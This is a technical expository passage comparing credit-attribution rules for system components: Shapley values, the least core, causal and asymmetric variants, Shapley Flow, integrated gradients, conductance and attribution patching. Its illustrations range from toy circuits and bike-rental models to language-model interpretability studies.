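Li and colleagues compared six nonlinear rules with eleven semivalues on 12 datasets. The players were the input features of decision-tree models, not components. A nonlinear rule had the highest inclusion AUC on ten datasets, but on six of those it beat the best semivalue by less than 2%. No single rule was best on every dataset. The rule with $p = 5$ beat all the semivalues on eight datasets, and the egalitarian least core did so on five. This is decent evidence that requiring additivity can worsen a ranking, though usually only slightly.

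The least core has a clearer advantage when a part helps a weak system and harms a strong one. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026) gives an example with four useful players, who add 6, 8, 12 and 14, and two "distractors", who add 5 each. A group earns a bonus of 60 if it includes all four useful players and no distractor. All six players together earn 50, and removing both distractors would raise this to 100. Yet each distractor has a Shapley value of 3, because it destroys the bonus in few of the orders in which the players can join. Removing only one distractor lowers earnings by 5, so single lesions don't reveal the harm either. The egalitarian least core gives each distractor −10.

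It also gives each useful player 17.5, which hides the differences between them. The *nucleolus*, which goes on to minimize the second-largest shortfall, then the third and so on, keeps their order. A standard solver with no rule for choosing among equally good divisions gave one distractor 5 and the other −25, although the two are interchangeable.

Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, found the same pattern in an image classifier. They trained it on pictures in which every dog and 30% of the cats had a red marker. Adding the marker to a cat picture raised the score for "cat" when little of the cat was visible but lowered it when most of the cat was visible. For most of 100 cat pictures, the Shapley value gave the marker more credit than the least core did. They present the least core as a complement to the Shapley value. Results on other tasks are mixed.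 When *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) used both rules to find the most important training data, the least core did better on some datasets and the Shapley value on another.

### In defense of additive rules

Nonlinear rules also lose information, because they too reduce $2^n$ outcomes to $n$ scores. Multiplying all the errors of a p-norm rule's best fit by a million leaves it the best fit, so very different systems can get the same scores. Nonlinear rules also depend on the scale of $v$, as does the inclusion AUC.

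Researchers also want more from scores than a good ranking. If a machine produces heat and light and its parts fail in random order, the average loss of energy when a part fails is the average loss of heat plus the average loss of light, so additivity follows from arithmetic for that question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that efficient and linear scores can do no better than guessing at some questions about a model's behavior. They advise researchers to define the task first, since testing the model directly may then work better than any elaborate attribution method.

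Additive rules are also easier to estimate. A researcher can average a random sample of marginal contributions, or fit a regression to randomly chosen intact sets, as *SPEX* (2025) does for Banzhaf values. The researcher can then use the same lesions for every recorded outcome. The least core depends on the set with the largest shortfall, which a sample can easily miss. In Kera and colleagues' artificial games, the egalitarian least core identified distractors perfectly from all the sets, but its average precision fell to 0.88 with a tenth of the sets. The Shapley value did worse in both cases, falling from 0.79 to 0.55, so being easier to estimate didn't help it find harmful players.

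Tian and colleagues keep the additive scores but don't add them across tasks. They calculate a Shapley value for each training example on each test question, which takes almost no extra computation because measuring average accuracy already requires the answer to every question. They then choose examples one at a time, giving less weight to further credit on questions that the chosen examples already cover. In their main experiments, this method selected better training data than ordinary Shapley values at every size they tried.

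Adding Shapley values across tasks can hide which task each component serves. Suppose A and B can each earn 1 on one task but earn no more together, while C earns 0.4 on another. Their total Shapley values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0.4, so a researcher who keeps the top two keeps A and B, which earn 1. The separate scores for each task show that A and B serve the same one. Keeping A and C would earn 1.4.

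## Should upstream and downstream components be treated alike?

A smoke alarm has a sensor that feeds a siren, and it works only if both parts do. Each part has a Shapley value of 1/2, because the value averages over the two orders in which the parts can be added, and the part added second gets the credit. In one of these orders, the siren comes first and has nothing feeding it.

Someone who knows the wiring may object to the order that starts with the siren, because signals travel only from the sensor to the siren. Dropping that order gives the siren 1 and the sensor 0, and keeping only that order reverses these values. Both rules satisfy every Shapley axiom except symmetry.

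Lamp C and batteries A and B also have a causal order, because the batteries feed the lamp. In *upstream-first* orders, each component comes on only after everything that feeds it. These orders give the lamp 1 and each battery 0. Downstream-first orders give the lamp 0 and each battery 1/2. The batteries get equal scores in both cases because neither feeds the other.

### Why causes usually gain from going first

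Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, proposed averaging over upstream-first orders to give more credit to root causes, although such orders may seem to do the opposite. Their players are the inputs of a predictive model, and their $v(S)$ is the model's average output over the data that match the inputs in $S$. Under this $v$, knowing a cause already provides information about its effects.

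Suppose a model predicts 200 bike rentals on hot days and 100 on cold ones. Half of the days are hot, and these are exactly the summer days. The model uses only the temperature, but knowing that it is summer is enough to know that the model predicts 200.

| Upstream and downstream | Neither | Only upstream | Only downstream | Both | Upstream's score, upstream first | Downstream's score, upstream first |
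|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor and siren | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Season and temperature | 150 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 50 | 0 |

The sensor and siren are synergistic, so whichever comes last gets the credit. Season and temperature are redundant as information, so the credit goes to whichever comes first. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same contrast, in which late positions get more credit when an outcome needs every member of a group and early positions get more when any one member is enough.

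Frye and colleagues tested their rule on a network that uses census data to predict whether someone earns over $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight inputs. Sex had a fairly small Shapley value but the largest asymmetric Shapley value, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which the model also uses.

The smoke alarm can show either pattern, depending on how the experimenter intervenes. In an ordinary lesion study, an intact siren responds to whatever signal it receives, so it stays silent without the sensor. If the experimenter instead forces parts to their normal outputs and lets the others respond, forcing either part makes the alarm sound. The parts then look redundant, and upstream-first orders give the sensor all the credit. Readers who are told only that causes went first therefore can't tell which parts the rule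 favors.

### Building the causal order into the outcomes

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, argue that there is no need to restrict the orders. They change $v$ instead:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big].$$

The *do* means that someone sets the inputs in $S$ to their values, while the remaining inputs still depend on their causes. For example, setting the season would change the temperature, but heating the city would not change the season. The scores are ordinary Shapley values of this $v$, so they satisfy all four axioms.

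In their bike example, the model predicts $\beta x_2$ from temperature $x_2$ alone, and season $x_1$ shifts the expected temperature by $\alpha x_1$. Both variables are measured from their averages.

| Rule | Season | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore causal links between inputs | 0 | $\beta x_2$ |
| Causal Shapley value | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ | $\beta x_2 - \tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ |
| Causal $v$ with upstream-first orders | $\alpha\beta x_1$ | $\beta x_2 - \alpha\beta x_1$ |

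If the model instead uses season and ignores temperature, temperature's causal Shapley value is zero, because setting the temperature doesn't change the season. Averaging over matching data would still give temperature credit, because temperature predicts season in the data. Lifting got credit the same way in the hiring example.

The choice affects attributions in real bike-rental data from Washington, D.C. Heskes and colleagues compared a day in October with one in December 2012. Both days were about 13 degrees Celsius, and the model predicted about 6,100 and 6,200 rentals, respectively. Ignoring causal links gives nearly the same explanation for both days, although 13 degrees is warm for December. Upstream-first orders put most of the emphasis on season, while causal Shapley values credit both season and temperature.

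Restricting the orders also makes scores sensitive to causal arrows that have no effect. For example, if a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent inputs is 1, each input has a Shapley value of 1/4 when the output is 1. If a researcher adds an arrow of strength zero from the first input to the second, the asymmetric scores are 0 and 1/2. Symmetric and asymmetric scores can therefore differ when independent inputs interact inside the model, although *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) states that they coincide when $v$ treats the inputs as independent.

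### Crediting connections

Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020) object to both approaches in *Shapley Flow*. Upstream-first orders can give an immediate cause no credit, and causal Shapley values make a variable share its credit with the variables downstream of it merely because those are also being scored. They instead score the connections in the causal graph.

A line drawn through the graph can separate the original causes from the final outcome. *Shapley Flow* requires the scores of the connections crossing any such line to add up to the total change in the outcome. If two such lines cross the same connection, its score must be the same for both, a condition called *boundary consistency*. Together with versions of dummy and linearity, these conditions determine the scores uniquely.

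To calculate them, the method follows one route at a time from a cause to the outcome, updating each connection along the way. It credits the resulting change in the outcome to every connection on that route. Finally, it averages the credits over the orders in which it can explore the branches. The credit flowing into any intermediate component equals the credit flowing out.

For the smoke alarm, the connections from smoke to sensor, sensor to siren, and siren to outcome each score 1. Efficiency applies to each cut rather than to the list of parts, so nobody has to choose which of the two parts to credit. This seems to me the most natural way to describe a chain, but it doesn't divide the outcome among components.

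Wang and colleagues checked the scores on linear models, using random 10-variable graphs and health data on 9,932 people. Only Shapley Flow matched both the direct and the indirect effect of every variable, which is unsurprising because the rival rules give each variable a single number and the test requires two. Shapley Flow also needs a complete causal graph without loops.

### Crediting only what a component adds

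Suppose train B waits for train A when A is late, and train C waits for B. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2020) attributes to B only the part of C's delay that B adds to the delay caused by A.

They write the final outcome as a function of the independent variation, or "noise", that arises at each component:

$$X_n = F(N_1, \dots, N_n).$$

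The noise terms become the players. The worth of a set of them is how much knowing their values reduces uncertainty about $X_n$, and the ordinary Shapley value divides the total among them. If each train adds its own delay to the one it inherits, and these added delays have variances of 9, 4 and 1, then the trains' scores equal those variances. Forcing B to run on time would remove 13 of the 14 units of variance, because it would also block the delay inherited from A.

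All four axioms hold for the noise terms. Janzing and colleagues keep symmetry because they consider it arbitrary for the scores to depend on a chosen order. But a component that only passes on its input scores zero, and the scores depend on how far upstream the model extends. If the model leaves out train A, train B's score also includes A's delays.

This is a good way to find which machine on a production line introduces variation in the products. It doesn't suit most trained networks, because their output depends only on their input. Their components have no noise of their own, so they would all score zero.

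### Mixing a causal order with weights

*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* lets the researcher specify which components must precede others and give each component a weight. The method builds an order from last to first, choosing at each step among the components for which all the components they feed have already been placed. A larger weight makes a component more likely to come late. With equal weights, every permitted order is equally likely.

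The rule replaces symmetry with a *maximal support* axiom. If an outcome requires every member of a group, and the group includes everything upstream of its members, only the members at the downstream end get credit. In the smoke alarm, the siren gets all the credit, whatever the weights, because only one order of the components is left.

The rule was designed for copied data, where symmetry gives a copier as much credit as the original owner. In one experiment, eight providers supplied 800 training images, some of them copied or adapted from other providers. The ordinary Shapley value gave the copier too much credit, while using orders that put the originals first could reveal that the copies did harm. Copying for payment is a real problem in a data market, but that problem doesn't arise when a neuron repeats another's signal.

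The scores also depend on the causal graph. On the census data, a coarse graph and a more detailed one gave noticeably different scores. Changing a single arrow in the detailed graph usually moved the scores by less than 5%, but a few arrows had a much larger effect.

The table shows the results of applying each proposal to the smoke alarm. The entries for the intrinsic contribution count the arrival of smoke as the sensor's own variation, and those for Shapley Flow are the credit on each part's outgoing connection.

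| Rule | What it changes | Sensor | Siren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Asymmetric Shapley value, upstream first | Drops symmetry | 0 | 1 |
| Priority-Aware Shapley value | Replaces symmetry with an order and weights | 0 | 1 |
| Causal Shapley value | Changes $v$ and keeps the axioms | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley Flow | Scores connections and applies efficiency to each cut | 1 | 1 |
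| Intrinsic causal contribution | Makes each part's own variation the player | 1 | 0 |

### The case for symmetry

Symmetry requires equal scores for an upstream and a downstream component only when they are interchangeable, as in the smoke alarm. If an upstream component feeds several others, silencing it usually does more damage, so its Shapley value is higher.

A lesion is already an intervention. When an experimenter silences the sensor, the siren falls silent too, and the measured outcome includes that effect. Lesion data therefore don't need the correction that Heskes and colleagues made for observational data. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, likewise apply the ordinary Shapley value to agents whose decisions affect later ones, because the total reward already includes those effects. They find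 a different fault with it, which is that an agent's share of the blame can rise when the agent improves its own behavior.

If $v$ already contains the causal effects, restricting the orders adds a judgement about responsibility, as Tran-Truong, Le and Nguyen (2026) acknowledge in *FedMark-FM*. They propose using upstream-first orders to pay the organizations that supply parts of a language-model pipeline. In their example, two suppliers provide documents and a third provides an adapter, a small add-on to the model that is useless without documents.

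| Suppliers taking part | none | One document supplier | Adapter | Both document suppliers | One document supplier and adapter | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Under the Shapley value, each supplier receives 2. With upstream-first orders, the document suppliers receive 1.5 each and the adapter's supplier receives 3. Reversing the orders would give the document suppliers 3 each and the adapter's supplier nothing. Tran-Truong and colleagues call their choice of order a design decision, not a claim that upstream inputs are worthless. In their tests, this choice changed which suppliers the system selected but made no detectable difference to its accuracy.

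People's intuitions don't settle the question either. Heskes and colleagues cite one theory that people judge causes by imagining various scenarios, which resembles averaging over all orders. They also cite another theory that people mainly blame the root cause when events unfold in time.

For machines that wear out, the choice depends on which parts fail first. The siren should get a score of 1 if sirens always fail before sensors, but the wiring doesn't make them fail in that order.

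A better argument for upstream-first orders in neural networks is that every working component receives its normal input. In other orders, a downstream component can be switched on while its inputs are still silenced. It then has to work with replacement values, which risks the spoofing that Li and Janson describe. But with upstream-first orders, the experimenter never sees how downstream components respond to upstream damage.

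### A network with skip connections

In a strict chain of ten layers, orders that turn on upstream layers first give all the credit to the last layer, because nothing reaches the output until that layer is on. The score then reflects only the layer's position. Many networks have *skip connections*, which carry a layer's signal past later layers. Early layers can then affect the output directly, so the scores can reflect more than position.

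In each network below, component 1 adds a signal of 1 to the output and also feeds component 2. In the first network, component 2 doubles the signal and adds the result to the output, which is then 3. In the other two, component 2 is the suppressor or the backup from the earlier discussion of self-repair. The suppressor cancels 70% of the signal, and the backup supplies 0.7 only when component 1 is missing. Each cell gives the scores of components 1 and 2.

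| What component 2 does | Shapley value | Upstream first | Downstream first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds on the signal | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 and 0 |
| Suppresses the signal | 0.65 and −0.35 | 1 and −0.7 | 0.3 and 0 |
| Backs up the signal | 0.65 and 0.35 | 1 and 0 | 0.3 and 0.7 |

Here the upstream-first scores measure what each component adds in normal operation. The suppressor subtracts 0.7, and the idle backup adds nothing. This is an advantage for a researcher who wants to credit components for what they do rather than what they could do. The scores also require three measurements instead of four.

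The same scores poorly predict the damage from removing a component. In the first network, they rank component 2 higher, although removing component 1 lowers the outcome by 3 and removing component 2 lowers it by only 2. The Shapley value correctly ranks component 1 higher without information about the wiring, because the lesions show that component 2 depends on component 1. Downstream-first orders give component 1 its exact single-lesion score, but they give component 2 no credit for building on the signal.

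Shapley Flow assigns credit to each route separately. In the first network, it gives 1 to the direct route and 2 to the route through component 2. The credit flowing through component 1 is therefore 3 and through component 2 is 2, which in this network equal their single-lesion scores.

### A system with feedback

Suppose two neurons excite each other and keep up a rhythm only if both work. Their lesion outcomes match those of the smoke alarm, but neither neuron is upstream. The Shapley value gives each 1/2, and the wiring gives no reason to prefer one order over the other. Fakhar and Hilgetag's game-playing network also contains a loop, since neuron 0 feeds itself.

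Causal effects can still matter when components have no causal order. Heskes and colleagues compare two explanations of why obesity and sleep apnea occur together. Setting one condition changes the other if each worsens the other, but not if a shared genetic cause produces both. Their $v$ distinguishes these cases, while restricting the orders can't, because neither condition comes before the other in either case.

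Lee and colleagues extend the priority-aware rule to loops by making unwanted orders less likely instead of forbidding them. With equal weights for the components, the probability of an order $R$ is

$$p(R) \propto e^{-\beta V(R)},$$

where $V(R)$ adds up the strengths of the priorities that the order violates, and $\beta$ sets how much violations count. If the two neurons have equally strong priorities over each other, both orders remain equally likely and the scores stay at 1/2. If neuron 1's priority has a strength of 2 and neuron 2's has a strength of 1, then at $\beta = 1$ neuron 1 comes first 73% of the time. Neuron 2, which completes the rhythm in those cases, scores 0.73.

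The data don't determine $\beta$. Lee and colleagues used the method to value 20 language models that answered questions jointly, and took the priorities from people's preferences between pairs of models. GPT-4 scored 1.26 with no priorities and 6.85 with strong ones. Its score fell to 1.05 when they added an equally strong preference for putting open-source models early. They conclude that the evaluator has to choose the balance and should report how the scores change with it.

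A researcher can restore a causal order by treating each neuron at each moment as a separate component, since activity at one moment affects only later moments. But the scores then measure when a neuron's activity matters, and their sum for each neuron does not generally equal the effect of a permanent lesion.

The order of lesions can change the physical outcome. A car engine needs its starter motor to start but not to keep running. If the starter is removed after ignition, the engine keeps running, but if it is removed before, the engine never starts, even though the same parts remain in both cases. No single $v(S)$ describes both, so the experimenter has to fix a procedure, such as restarting the system after every lesion, before applying any of these rules.

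## What changes when components are weakened instead of removed?

Experimenters can weaken a component instead of switching it off, for example by dimming a lamp, cooling a brain region slightly or multiplying a neuron's output by 0.9. In such a *graded lesion*, each component $i$ has a strength $x_i$ between 0 (off) and 1 (normal). The outcome is a function $f(x_1, \dots, x_n)$, and $v(S)$ is its value when the components in $S$ have strength 1 and the rest have strength 0.

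Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published a rule for functions of this kind in 1974, and economists have used it to divide costs. The *Aumann–Shapley rule* turns all the components up together and credits each with the rise that comes from its own increase:

$$\text{AS}_i(f) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(t, \dots, t)\, dt.$$

The partial derivative is the rate at which the outcome rises when only component $i$ gets stronger. At each moment, the components' rates add up to the total rate at which the outcome rises, so the scores add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, as efficiency requires.

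Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, brought the rule to machine learning under the name *integrated gradients*. They score a model's inputs, such as pixels, by moving from a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\, dt.$$

The baseline needs as much care as the replacement value in a lesion study.

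### What on/off lesions miss

Suppose a signal passes twice through amplifier X and once through amplifier Y, and each pass multiplies it by the amplifier's strength. The output is $f = x^2y$. It is 1 when both amplifiers are on and 0 when either is off, so the on/off outcomes match those of a lamp with one battery, and each amplifier has a Shapley value of 1/2. The Aumann–Shapley scores are

$$\text{X: } \int_0^1 2t \cdot t\, dt = \tfrac23, \qquad \text{Y: } \int_0^1 t^2\, dt = \tfrac13.$$

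X scores higher because the output, $x^2y$, is more sensitive to it. Lowering X to 90% cuts the output to 81%, while lowering Y to 90% cuts it only to 90%. Switching the components fully on or off can't reveal this difference, since $xy$, $x^2y$ and $x^{100}y$ all give the same four outcomes. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) show that integrated gradients divides the credit for any such product in proportion to the exponents, so X gets 100/101 of the credit for $x^{100}y$. They call the Shapley value's equal split naive. The unequal split suits amplifiers that weaken gradually, but the equal split isn't naive if the amplifiers only fail completely, because losing either one then silences the system.

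Sundararajan and Najmi relate ordinary Shapley values to Aumann–Shapley scores by dividing each component's strength into $m$ equal steps and treating every step as a separate player. As $m$ grows, the total Shapley value of a component's steps approaches its Aumann–Shapley score. For $x^2y$, X's total is $(4m-1)/(6m)$, which is 1/2 for one step, 7/12 for two and 0.65 for ten, and tends to 2/3.

The rules agree whenever $f$ is multilinear, like the lamp's reliability function. No strength then appears twice in a product, so every product splits equally among the components in it, as a Harsanyi dividend does under the Shapley value. Setting one component to half strength gives the average of the outcomes with it on and with it off, so graded lesions provide no information beyond what on/off lesions provide.

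### Backups and bottlenecks

The Aumann–Shapley rule weakens all the components together, so it never tests a backup at full strength with the main component off. Suppose generator A can supply 100 kilowatts and generator B can supply 99, and a building draws on whichever is stronger. When both are weakened by the same proportion, A is still stronger, so A scores 100 and B scores 0. Their Shapley values are 50.5 and 49.5. A researcher who relied on the Aumann–Shapley scores would conclude that B does nothing.

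If both generators can supply exactly 100, the rule gives no answer because it uses the partial derivatives of $\max(x, y)$ at points where $x = y$. Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that these derivatives do not exist there.

The rule is better than the Shapley value at finding bottlenecks. If the first stage of a production line can process 9 tons an hour and the second can process 10, the first stage limits the output at every common strength, so the rule gives it all 9 tons of credit. The Shapley value gives each stage 4.5. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case and consider the choice between the two results somewhat subjective. An engineer deciding which stage to speed up should prefer the rule's result, but that result can change abruptly. If the engineer upgrades the first stage to 11 tons an hour, the line's output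 rises to 10 and the rule's score for that stage drops from 9 to 0, while its Shapley value rises from 4.5 to 5.

### Axioms for graded lesions

Shapley's uniqueness theorem does not hold when component strengths vary continuously. Sundararajan and Najmi note that infinitely many rules then satisfy efficiency, linearity, symmetry and dummy. The Aumann–Shapley rule and the on/off Shapley value both satisfy all four, so choosing between the two rules requires a further axiom.

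One candidate is *symmetric monotonicity*, which resembles Young's strong monotonicity. Suppose that, at every combination of strengths, a small increase in component $i$ adds at least as much to the outcome as the same increase in component $j$. Then $i$ must score at least as high as $j$, even if the two belong to different systems with the same number of components. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that, for smooth functions, only the Aumann–Shapley rule satisfies this condition together with efficiency, linearity and dummy.

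Another candidate is *proportionality*. If two pumps add 5 and 1 liters to a tank and the outcome depends only on the total, their scores should be in the ratio 5 to 1. When the outcome is the cube of the total, 216, the Aumann–Shapley rule gives 180 and 36, while the on/off Shapley value gives 170 and 46. The theorem also needs linearity, efficiency, independence from units of measurement, and no negative scores when strengthening a component never lowers the outcome, in order to single out the Aumann–Shapley rule. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models.

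The on/off Shapley value satisfies a rival axiom, *demand monotonicity*, which says that a component that only helps can't lose credit by getting bigger. The Aumann–Shapley rule violates this axiom, as the upgraded production line shows. Symmetric monotonicity seems right for a score meant to measure sensitivity, and demand monotonicity for one meant to reward capacity.

### Must the path be straight?

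The Aumann–Shapley rule follows a straight line from everything off to everything on, but the components could also get stronger at different speeds. For any path $\gamma$, the corresponding *path method* gives component $i$ the score

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t))\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt.$$

The scores always have the right total, but the path decides how to divide it. For $x^2y$:

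| How the amplifiers get stronger | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| X fully, then Y | 0 | 1 |
| Y fully, then X | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the two orders above (Shapley value) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Y lags behind: $x = t$, $y = t^2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Together: $x = y = t$ (Aumann–Shapley) | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| X lags behind: $x = t^2$, $y = t$ | 4/5 | 1/5 |

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the axioms determine which attribution method to use, but the two claims behind their argument are wrong as stated. They claimed that only path methods satisfy efficiency, linearity and dummy, and that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

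Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, traced the first claim to a theorem about sharing costs. That theorem assumes that costs never fall as demand rises and that nobody pays a negative share. Neither assumption holds for neural networks, so nothing prevents a path from doubling back. For example, a path can turn Y up and then X up, turn Y down and then X down, and finally turn Y up and then X up again. This path gives X a score of 2 and Y a score of −1, although turning Y up never lowers the output. Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding the ban on negative scores in such cases. The only rules that remain are averages over paths that never double back, much as Weber's theorem allows only averages over orders.

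Lerma and Lucas disproved the second claim. Symmetry constrains only inputs that have the same starting value and the same final value, so a rule can follow a curve when either value differs. They call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines.

Their objection doesn't affect components whose strengths all run from 0 to 1. Lerma and Lucas prove that on a smooth, steadily rising path, symmetry forces any two such strengths to rise at the same rate. This result applies only to rules that use a single path, though. The Shapley value averages over many paths and is also symmetric, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged. They preferred one path mainly because it takes less computation. For an image of 10,000 pixels, a single random order takes 10,000 runs of the network, while integrated gradients needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations in total.

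They also suspected that on/off combinations look unlike anything the network saw in training. A straight path from a black image passes through darker versions of the same picture, whereas on/off combinations mix original pixels with black ones. Some methods, such as *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), use the model to shape the path. These methods give up additivity, because the path may differ between two outcome measures.

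### Scoring neurons by changing the input

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended integrated gradients to a network's internal parts. They don't weaken the neurons directly. Instead, they brighten the picture gradually from black and track each neuron's output $y$ as it responds. The neuron's *conductance* is

$$\text{Cond}_y = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{dt}\,dt.$$

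This compact form comes from *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018), which showed that conductance is a path method applied to a hidden layer. The path is usually curved because neurons respond to brightness in different ways.

The conductances within each layer, not those across the whole network, add up to the whole change in the output. If smoke gradually reaches the alarm from the previous section, the sensor and the siren each have a conductance of 1, whereas weakening the two parts together under the Aumann–Shapley rule gives them 1/2 each. Accounting by layers resembles the cuts in Shapley Flow. It works only if the whole signal passes through the layer, and in a network with skip connections, part of the signal bypasses the neurons being scored.

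Lundstrom and colleagues divide the credit further, by pixel as well as by neuron. In a photograph of two traffic lights, they ranked one layer's neurons by the credit each carried from the pixels around one light. When they set the top 1% to zero, the model's confidence stayed high (0.981 before, 0.996 after), but the pixel scores shifted to the other light. When they instead removed the top 1% as ranked by ordinary conductance, the pixel scores scattered.

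They also observe that a neuron's output may rise and then fall as the picture brightens. The neuron can therefore end at the value it started from and still have a nonzero conductance. In that case, a lesion that replaced its output with the baseline value would change nothing.

Dhamdhere and colleagues found that conductance predicted the effect of ablating a filter less well than a simpler score, the filter's output multiplied by its gradient in the intact network. For each of 100 photographs, they selected the top 10 filters and ablated them one at a time. The damage had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance and 0.92 with the simpler score. They expected this, because removing one filter from an intact network is much like taking a gradient there. The filters selected by conductance still mattered, since ablating an average of 3.7 of them changed the predicted class.

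A correct total doesn't guarantee correct predictions for part of a layer either. Shrikumar and colleagues reset a tenth of a layer's neurons to their baseline outputs and predicted the effect by adding up those neurons' scores. In the second layer of a digit classifier, the average error was 256 for conductance and 255 for a single gradient times the change in output. It was 146 for DeepLIFT, which passes differences instead of gradients back through the network. DeepLIFT also took about 15 seconds, compared with 564 for conductance computed in ten steps.

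### Staying close to the intact network

Weakening all components together can badly disrupt a system. In a chain of ten layers that each multiply the signal by their strength, setting every layer to 90% leaves about 35% of the signal, and setting every layer to 50% leaves about a thousandth. The Aumann–Shapley rule weights all strengths from 0 to 1 equally, so much of the evidence it uses still comes from a system that barely works.

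Using only the gradient at full strength avoids this. *Attribution patching* does so to approximate *activation patching*, in which a researcher replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on another. Real patching takes one run per component or connection, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections. Attribution patching scores them all with two runs and one backward pass, which calculates the gradients. If $z$ and $z'$ are a component's outputs on the two prompts and $M$ is the measured outcome, the estimated effect is

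$$\hat\Delta = (z' - z)\cdot\nabla_z M.$$

The gradient estimates the effect of removing a single component, so even a perfect estimate would give zero to each of the lamp's two batteries, since either can light the lamp alone. Curvature adds further errors. For $x^2y$, the gradients at full strength ($x = y = 1$) are 2 and 1, although removing either amplifier lowers the output by exactly 1.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) combines attribution patching with integrated gradients in a method called EAP-IG. The method blends the numerical representations of the two prompts in five steps and averages the gradients over the steps. Each connection's score is this average times the full difference in its signal between the prompts. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, also tests a variant that blends the components' own outputs, which requires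 more computation as the number of layers grows.

| Method | What it weakens or blends | What the scores add up to |
|---|---|---|
| Aumann–Shapley rule on components | All components together | The whole outcome, once for the network |
| Conductance | The input | The whole outcome, in each layer that carries the full signal |
| Attribution patching | Nothing | No fixed total |
| EAP-IG | The input | No fixed total |

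Averaging gradients helps most when the outcome has *saturated*, meaning it no longer responds to small changes. For instance, suppose the outcome is how far a damaged model's predictions diverge from the intact model's. This divergence is at its minimum in the intact model, so every gradient there is zero. Attribution patching then gives every component a score of zero, while EAP-IG still gives components different scores.

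Hanna and colleagues tested the methods on six tasks by keeping only the highest-scoring connections and feeding the others signals from the second prompt. On subject-verb agreement, the connections chosen by attribution patching preserved none of the performance until 1,000 were kept, while EAP-IG did much better. On completing a sentence with the right name, real patching soon preserved over 80% of the performance, but both gradient methods levelled off at about 60%. EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the real effects on every task, higher than attribution patching's. However, they matched the real ranking better than attribution patching's scores did only among roughly the top 50 connections.

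### Recent comparisons with real patching

Attribution patching can be very accurate for the components that matter most. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared it with real patching of single heads in Llama-3.1-70B. Estimated and real effects had a correlation of 0.983, and the top 20 heads under each method overlapped by 95%. The correlation between the full rankings was only 0.60, so the estimates are much less useful for ordering the many heads with small effects.

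Attribution patching that is accurate in one model may not be accurate in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested it on two models that control robots. In GR00T N1.7, its estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the results of real patching. In π0.5, it predicted that changing the direction in an instruction would have the largest positive effect of any change tested, but real patching showed a negative effect. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports estimates that ran opposite to the measured effects once training had converged.

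In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds, not to curvature in the patched component. Correcting for that curvature made the estimates worse, with errors above 750%. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) had ruled out another possible cause, the step that rescales GPT-2 small's signals, because removing it did not noticeably improve the estimates.

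Zhang and Wang's remedy adds the curvature of the whole network:

$$\Delta \approx \nabla M\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the component's output and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. For amplifier X in $x^2y$, $\delta$ is −1 and the estimate becomes $-2 + 1 = -1$, which is exactly right. The correction takes about three times as long as a backward pass. Applied in five smaller steps, it reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B, a scale at which they put the cost of integrated gradients at about 25 GPU-days per task. They suggest scoring every component with attribution patching and correcting only those where the curvature term is large compared with the first estimate. This is a sensible way to spend computing time.

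All these savings require gradients. A model built from decision trees has none, and neither does accuracy, because the number of right answers changes in jumps. Researchers who care about accuracy must therefore score a smoother substitute, such as a logit or the loss. A yeast cell or a pump has no gradients to read off either, so an experimenter would have to weaken each component slightly and measure the effect. That takes as many experiments as removing the components one at a time, and the experimenter would have to repeat them all at every step along the path.

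## Does the answer depend on how the system is divided into parts?

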